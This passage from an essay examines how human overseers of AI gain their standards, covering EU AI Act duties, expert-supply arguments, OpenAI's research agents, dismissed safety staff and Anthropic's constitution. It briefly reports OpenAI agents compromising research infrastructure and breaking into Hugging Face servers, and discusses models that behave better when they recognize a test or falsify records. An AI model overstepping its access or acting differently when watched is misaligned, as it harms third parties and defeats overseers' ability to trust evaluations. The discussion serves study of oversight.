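None of this replaced apprenticeship. New first officers still spend years flying beside captains, and the courses work partly by changing what they see there. Aviation is therefore evidence that a profession can correct what its apprenticeship teaches, but not that it could manage without one. However, automation has made flight engineers rare on modern airliners, and that junior post gave people years of watching captains make decisions. Researchers could compare captains who once held the post with captains who never did, to see which group listens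 better when a first officer raises a concern about fuel.

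## Human overseers of AI: where their standards would come from

Airlines decided what a first officer should do when a captain makes a mistake, and then made pilots practice it. Many organizations now give people a similar job overseeing AI systems, often without deciding where they will learn to do it. A human overseer is responsible for checking an AI system's work and can correct or stop the system. Examples include a recruiter who approves a computer's shortlist and a researcher who tests a new model before a company releases it.

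### Noticing, knowing and stopping

Suppose a company uses AI to rank job applicants, and a recruiter has to approve the top ten. For several weeks, nobody who took time off to care for a relative makes the list. The recruiter has to notice this pattern, which no single application shows. She also has to know that recruiters should judge people on whether they can do the job, and see that marking applicants down for a career break violates that standard. Then she has to delay a list that her manager wants by five o'clock.

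She would learn to notice problems mostly by reading hundreds of applications herself and finding out later how the people she picked turned out. A course can teach her the standard, but she will recognize a breach sooner if she has argued about real cases with colleagues. Her willingness to delay the list may come from her upbringing, as Hovd would expect, or from having seen a senior recruiter do it, and it also depends on what happened to the last person who tried.

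An overseer can have some of these abilities and lack the others. The flight engineer over Portland saw the fuel running low but did not insist. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, observe that research on oversight mostly covers procedures and technical knowledge, and much less often moral judgment and responsibility. They also cite evidence that some people follow a computer's advice into mistakes, while others reject it in favor of less accurate human forecasts. A recruiter therefore can't do the job well by simply approving every list or blocking every list.

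### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight when organizations use AI in ways it classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. *Article 26* requires these organizations to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and stop using the system if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights.

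The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit. For AI built into regulated products, the high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The wording on competence and training stayed the same, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

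One reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to help companies comply were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

Competence and training cover much of what the recruiter needs to notice the pattern and know that it is wrong. Authority lets her hold up the list, but the law does not mention willingness to do so. Her employer has the duty to stop a dangerous system but may not learn of the danger unless she reports it. The article also lets the employer organize oversight in its own way and does not specify how an overseer should have become competent. An employer could therefore choose someone who has ranked applicants for ten years or someone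 who took a course last week, and argue that either was competent enough.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams that have to document their human oversight often point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough. Like the engineer's seal on the Hyatt drawings, a chart shows who is responsible but not whether that person checked the work.

### A shared supply of experts

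The law assumes that competent people will be available to hire. In *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, Lovett (2026) argues that AI may reduce their supply. He draws on the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who in 1968 described herders sharing a pasture. Each herder gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Lovett thinks a profession's experts are a similar shared resource, because any firm can hire them, including firms that trained nobody. A firm that replaces its beginners with AI keeps all the savings, while the eventual shortage of experts affects every firm.

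For example, suppose that turning a beginner into an expert costs a firm 100, net of the value of her work while learning, and that her expertise is worth 300 over her career. She will probably change jobs, so only 60 of that reaches the firm that trained her, and the rest goes to her in salary and to her later employers. The firm would lose 40 by training her, so it doesn't, and the profession misses out on a net gain of 200. She can no longer cover the cost with routine work, as Rayo's juniors did, because AI does that work more cheaply.

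Lovett points out that firms used to train people because they needed someone to do the junior work, and this produced experts without anyone having to plan for them. He expects the loss of new experts to go unnoticed for years, because the experts a firm can hire today began their training five to twenty years ago. He estimates that if firms stopped taking beginners in 2023, the shortage would appear between 2030 and 2045.

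Lovett also argues that the same experts are needed to check AI. People can learn to spot nonsense, bad formatting and contradictions without knowing a field well. But some errors look plausible to anyone who lacks deep knowledge, such as a risk assessment with correct arithmetic and a false assumption. Lovett calls the dependence of good checking on this knowledge the "Validation Tether". If he is right, firms that rely on AI while training fewer people have a greater need for expert checkers but produce fewer of them. Bainbridge made a similar point about individual plants in 1983, and Lovett extends it to whole professions.

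Some of Lovett's evidence suggests a different problem. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, 80.7% of participants noticed errors in an AI's recommendations but went on following bad advice. Lovett thinks they sensed something was wrong but lacked the knowledge to say what. They may instead have known enough but been reluctant to overrule the AI, in which case practice in objecting would help more than further expertise. Lovett partly accepts this, writing that overseers need a habit of questioning as well as knowledge. He says people learn to question authority during apprenticeship, but apprenticeship did not teach the crew over Portland to do so.

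Lovett calls the depletion of a whole profession's expertise a prediction and "not an observed outcome", and says the supply of experts remains healthy in most fields. But he treats it as established that individual people who use AI do worse when they have to work without it. He cites the Polish colonoscopy study among others, though the research on colonoscopy conflicts.

His claim that firms have no reason to train is also too strong for some occupations. If Garicano and Rayo are right, the problem should be worst where AI does beginners' work well without making experts much more productive. He expects software, financial analysis and legal research to be more vulnerable than medicine and engineering, where regulators require supervised practice.

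The argument assumes that AI will go on needing human oversight in work that matters. If AI becomes fully reliable on its own, Lovett says, the problem changes from a loss of expertise to a loss of jobs. By his timetable, people trained before 2023 can go on checking AI for many years, so if AI needed no checking by 2035, few firms would run short of experts. If it remained almost reliable for decades, the shortage would be severe. Someone would also have to decide when AI had become reliable enough, and a profession that had already stopped training experts would be poorly placed to judge.

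Lovett suggests that firms have beginners work without AI before introducing it, and that professions periodically test members without it. He also mentions subsidies for firms that provide training, and voluntary credentials for people who have shown they can do the work unaided. He presents these as ideas to test. Professional associations in medicine, law and engineering could run some of them, but he thinks technology lacks bodies strong enough to do so.

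### An occupation without a license

Some people in technology work entirely on overseeing AI. Evaluators test what an AI model can do and how it behaves under pressure. Auditors check whether a company's safety claims are true. Safety researchers look for ways to make models behave well and to detect when they don't. None of them has to hold a license, pass an examination or complete a set number of supervised years, and no board can bar them for misconduct.

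Many overseers of AI learn through something close to an apprenticeship. After studying computer science or a related subject, they may join a fellowship in which an experienced researcher sets them a project and meets them regularly for a few months. MATS is one of the best known. The best fellows then get jobs at AI companies or at nonprofit evaluators such as METR, where they work alongside people who started only a few years earlier.

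A beginner in such a program has to decide whether to report that a test did not work, and whether to mention the nine runs that did not show the effect along with the one that did. These decisions resemble the night nurse's. A mentor who asks to see all ten runs teaches the beginner to report all of them.

Unlike a pilot's apprenticeship, these have no outside body to correct what they teach. A safety researcher at an AI company can learn which findings managers welcome, much as Breed's reporters learned their paper's policy. A researcher at a nonprofit faces less of that pressure but may depend on the company for access to its models. A newcomer who trained in both places would at least see that the two have different habits.

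### When agents do the junior research

AI companies are also automating the work from which such people might learn. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Until June, agents worked fewer hours than the company's research staff, but by mid-August the staff were using 3.1 workdays of agents' time for every workday of their own.

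OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026) report followed in November. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents did best at monitoring training runs (79% success) and worst at writing the code that runs finished models for users (25%).

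Monitoring a training run means watching a model's measurements for hours or days while it learns, and stepping in if something breaks. The work is dull and suits a beginner, who may be the first to see a model start to misbehave. In the automated plants Bainbridge described, people were left to do the watching, but AI agents are better at watching a run than at much of the work of building a model. They may well catch more faults, since they don't lose concentration. But a junior researcher who never watches a run has fewer chances to learn what a healthy one looks like.

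The September report also has limited evidence about contact between colleagues. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could bring experiments that were not working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that they moved to. OpenAI describes the change as removing a bottleneck. Researchers presumably get faster answers, and the staff who used to help them have more time for other work.

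On Lave and Wenger's account, some of those visits also taught newcomers how the place worked. A junior who asks why an experiment crashed may hear that the colleague across the table once announced a result caused by the same bug, and that he told everyone about the mistake the next day. An agent can fix the bug without the junior ever hearing that story. OpenAI did not measure whether such lessons are being lost, and its figures cover its whole research organization, including managers, so they can't show how the change affects beginners in particular.

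Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that humans are "still central to AI development". According to OpenAI, people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or release a system. In the six months before September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Correcting an agent partway through a task is good practice in noticing errors, and a junior who does it all day may learn quickly. But judging which results to pursue is a senior researcher's job, and the people who do it now learned by running their own experiments.

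People can also check only so much. At 3.1 agent-workdays for each researcher workday, a researcher who spent all eight hours checking would have about 19 minutes for each hour of an agent's work. Nathan Wood and Andrew Rebera, in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, suggest treating human judgment as a finite resource. A laboratory that did so would have to choose which work a person checks closely, and someone experienced would need to make that choice.

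OpenAI has shown that it can stop work. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra model further, because early evidence suggested the model might have critical abilities in hacking. The computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, but about 85% of the difference went to work on other models. An overseer who asks a company to stop one project may be asking it to give up less than it seems, though such a stop also does little to slow research overall.

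### The October dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

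OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and broken the trust its work required. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it has not published the details. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out".

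The three researchers published a four-page letter on October 8. They denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor Astra, which the technology publication The Information had reported on. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Wang said she heard that she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department did not remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. Balesni believed that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

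Both sides rely on norms that most people in the field would accept. Employees should protect confidential information, and people who work with an outside investigator should tell it what it needs to know. These norms conflict when the investigator needs something confidential. An older profession would have rules for that conflict, or at least a place to argue about it. The Hyatt engineers answered to a licensing board, an independent commission and a court that published its reasons. In this case, OpenAI investigated its own staff and reached a verdict, and the staff responded with a letter and posts on social media. Because OpenAI kept the evidence private, outsiders can't tell whether it enforced a reasonable rule or punished staff for being candid.

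OpenAI's other researchers have presumably drawn their own conclusions. If the company is right, they need to know which acts it considers unacceptable so that they can avoid them. If the three dismissed researchers are right, the lesson is that people can lose their jobs for speaking frankly to an investigator. For a junior who cannot find out which account is true, the cautious choice is to tell outsiders less. The dismissed researchers say that current employees have become afraid to speak up.

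A licensing board would not settle every such dispute. Its members would need to understand AI research, and many people with that knowledge have worked for one of a few companies or hope to. A published code on dealing with outside investigators would be easier to produce, and could specify what an employee may share without asking, who decides in doubtful cases, and how quickly. The company and its investigator could agree on one before the next incident. It would also make the EU's phrase "necessary support" more concrete, because an overseer who can lose her job for an honest disclosure has little support.

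### Moral exercises

Crafa and Scantamburlo propose training overseers' moral judgment directly. They took the idea of a "moral exercise" from Christian monasteries of the first millennium, where small communities made decisions by listening carefully to each member. In their version, each member of a group privately writes down the risks they see in a particular AI system, chooses the most important one, and does the same for ways to reduce it. They then read their choices aloud in turn, without explanation, while the others write down what they hear. Each person picks one recommendation made by someone else. In the full version, small groups then combine and rank the recommendations.

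The two researchers tried this three times in 2024. In July, 13 employees of a digital services company in Milan spent four hours on a virtual assistant it was developing to answer staff questions. They worried that outdated files would lead to wrong answers and that colleagues would talk to one another less. The company used a report of the session in developing the assistant. The same month, 20 people at a workshop on AI ethics in Germany spent 90 minutes on an imaginary university's AI tutor, and 15 students at a German university did a similar exercise in December.

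The participants in Milan rated the exercise 4.8 out of 5 for comfort, 4.8 for usefulness and 4.2 for how far it had stimulated ethical reflection. They all gave the top score to the statement that practicing one's moral abilities is useful at work. These ratings are opinions collected at the end of the session, and the people who ran the exercise also assessed it. Nobody compared the participants with people who had not taken part, or checked whether their own behavior later changed.

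The participants' written answers reveal more than the scores. The experts at the workshop tended to use stock phrases such as "human in the loop", and Crafa and Scantamburlo suspect that the topic was too remote from their own lives. The Milan employees, who might soon be using the assistant, wrote with fear, distrust and hope. Although all spoke English well, they tended to switch to Italian to give personal views. These responses fit the Dreyfus brothers' view that feeling matters in learning ethics, and suggest that overseers should practice on a system they will oversee, in the language they think in.

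The exercise seems best suited to helping people notice problems and put a standard into words. It removes the conditions that make stopping hard, because everyone gets a turn, nobody interrupts and no manager is waiting for the list. One student said that alone they would have put sustainability first, but the group concentrated on privacy. Listening to others may have improved that student's judgment, or taught the student to go along with the majority. Crafa and Scantamburlo also say that people would need to practice regularly for the exercises to have an effect, so one afternoon cannot substitute for years of supervised work.

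An employer could add the missing pressure cheaply. After the discussion, an instructor could give the recruiter a list with a planted fault, along with a message from an impatient manager, and see what she does. Airlines test first officers in a similar way.

### An AI trained to professional standards

If software does the work through which people learned their professional norms, perhaps the software can be trained to follow those norms. Anthropic has tried to do this with a long document, which it calls a constitution, that it uses to train its Claude models. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider what a conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, and then to adjust for how an AI's situation differs. The standards include doing careful work even if nobody will check it, being honest about mistakes and about what Claude did and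 did not do, and staying within the authority people have given it. Anthropic does not want standards to fall as AI does more of the work.

This may be an exception to the third step of the transmission argument, which holds that nothing else will carry the norms to newcomers. A model that charts breathing rates would not get tired at four in the morning and skip a reading. A company can also publish the text, hear objections and revise it, as the Canadian engineers did with their ceremony. If the training works, a junior who works with the model will see it admit errors several times a day, more often than most seniors do. Its example may teach less than a senior's, though, because the model has no reputation or promotion to lose by admitting a mistake.

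Designers also cannot foresee every case. In *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024) argue that the people who build a decision tool can only set general rules in advance, while the person using it has practical wisdom that no one can hand over. A program that plans delivery routes usually looks for the shortest one and rarely considers where the driver would like to stop for lunch. In its constitution, Anthropic tries to get round this by relying mostly on judgment instead of fixed rules, and a model that can talk to the driver could ask about lunch. Wood and Rebera go further, arguing on philosophical grounds that AI systems cannot exercise the kind of judgment a virtuous person does. They do not test any system's conduct.

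Bellenguez and colleagues also warn that when designers and users share responsibility, each may assume that a problem belongs to the other, as happened with the Hyatt connection. A hospital may assume that a model's maker has trained it to keep honest records, while the maker assumes that nurses will check them.

A flaw is harder to notice when everyone shares it. Bosk could see that bullying was not part of good surgery because other surgeons in the same department got the same results without it. If every ward used the same model, and it had learned in training to smooth over gaps in a chart, nobody would have a better example to compare it with.

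Someone therefore has to judge whether a model meets the standards in its maker's document. Researchers can run a model through the same simulated night shift thousands of times, which they could not do with a nurse. They can include a missing reading in some versions and a scolding manager in others, and count how often the model makes a false entry. The main difficulty is that a model may recognize a test and behave better than it would on a real ward, as a crew does when an examiner is aboard.

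The company that trained the model can run such tests, but it also profits from a good result. Outside evaluators such as METR are more credible, provided companies give them enough access and don't punish staff for talking to them. Another AI model could grade the tests. OpenAI already uses one to estimate how often its research agents succeed, but it counts only tasks with an outcome it can check, and honesty in a patient's chart often leaves no such outcome. A grader that learned its standards from the same document as the model it grades could also approve faults they share, a smaller version of the circularity that Dreyfus's critics objected to.

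Members of each profession could write the tests instead. An experienced nurse knows that breathing rates are the readings people make up, that two identical rows in a chart are suspicious, and that a frightened beginner might write "patient asleep" to explain a gap. She learned this by doing the rounds. Someone who had only approved a machine's charts would have trouble writing the test or telling whether the model had passed it.
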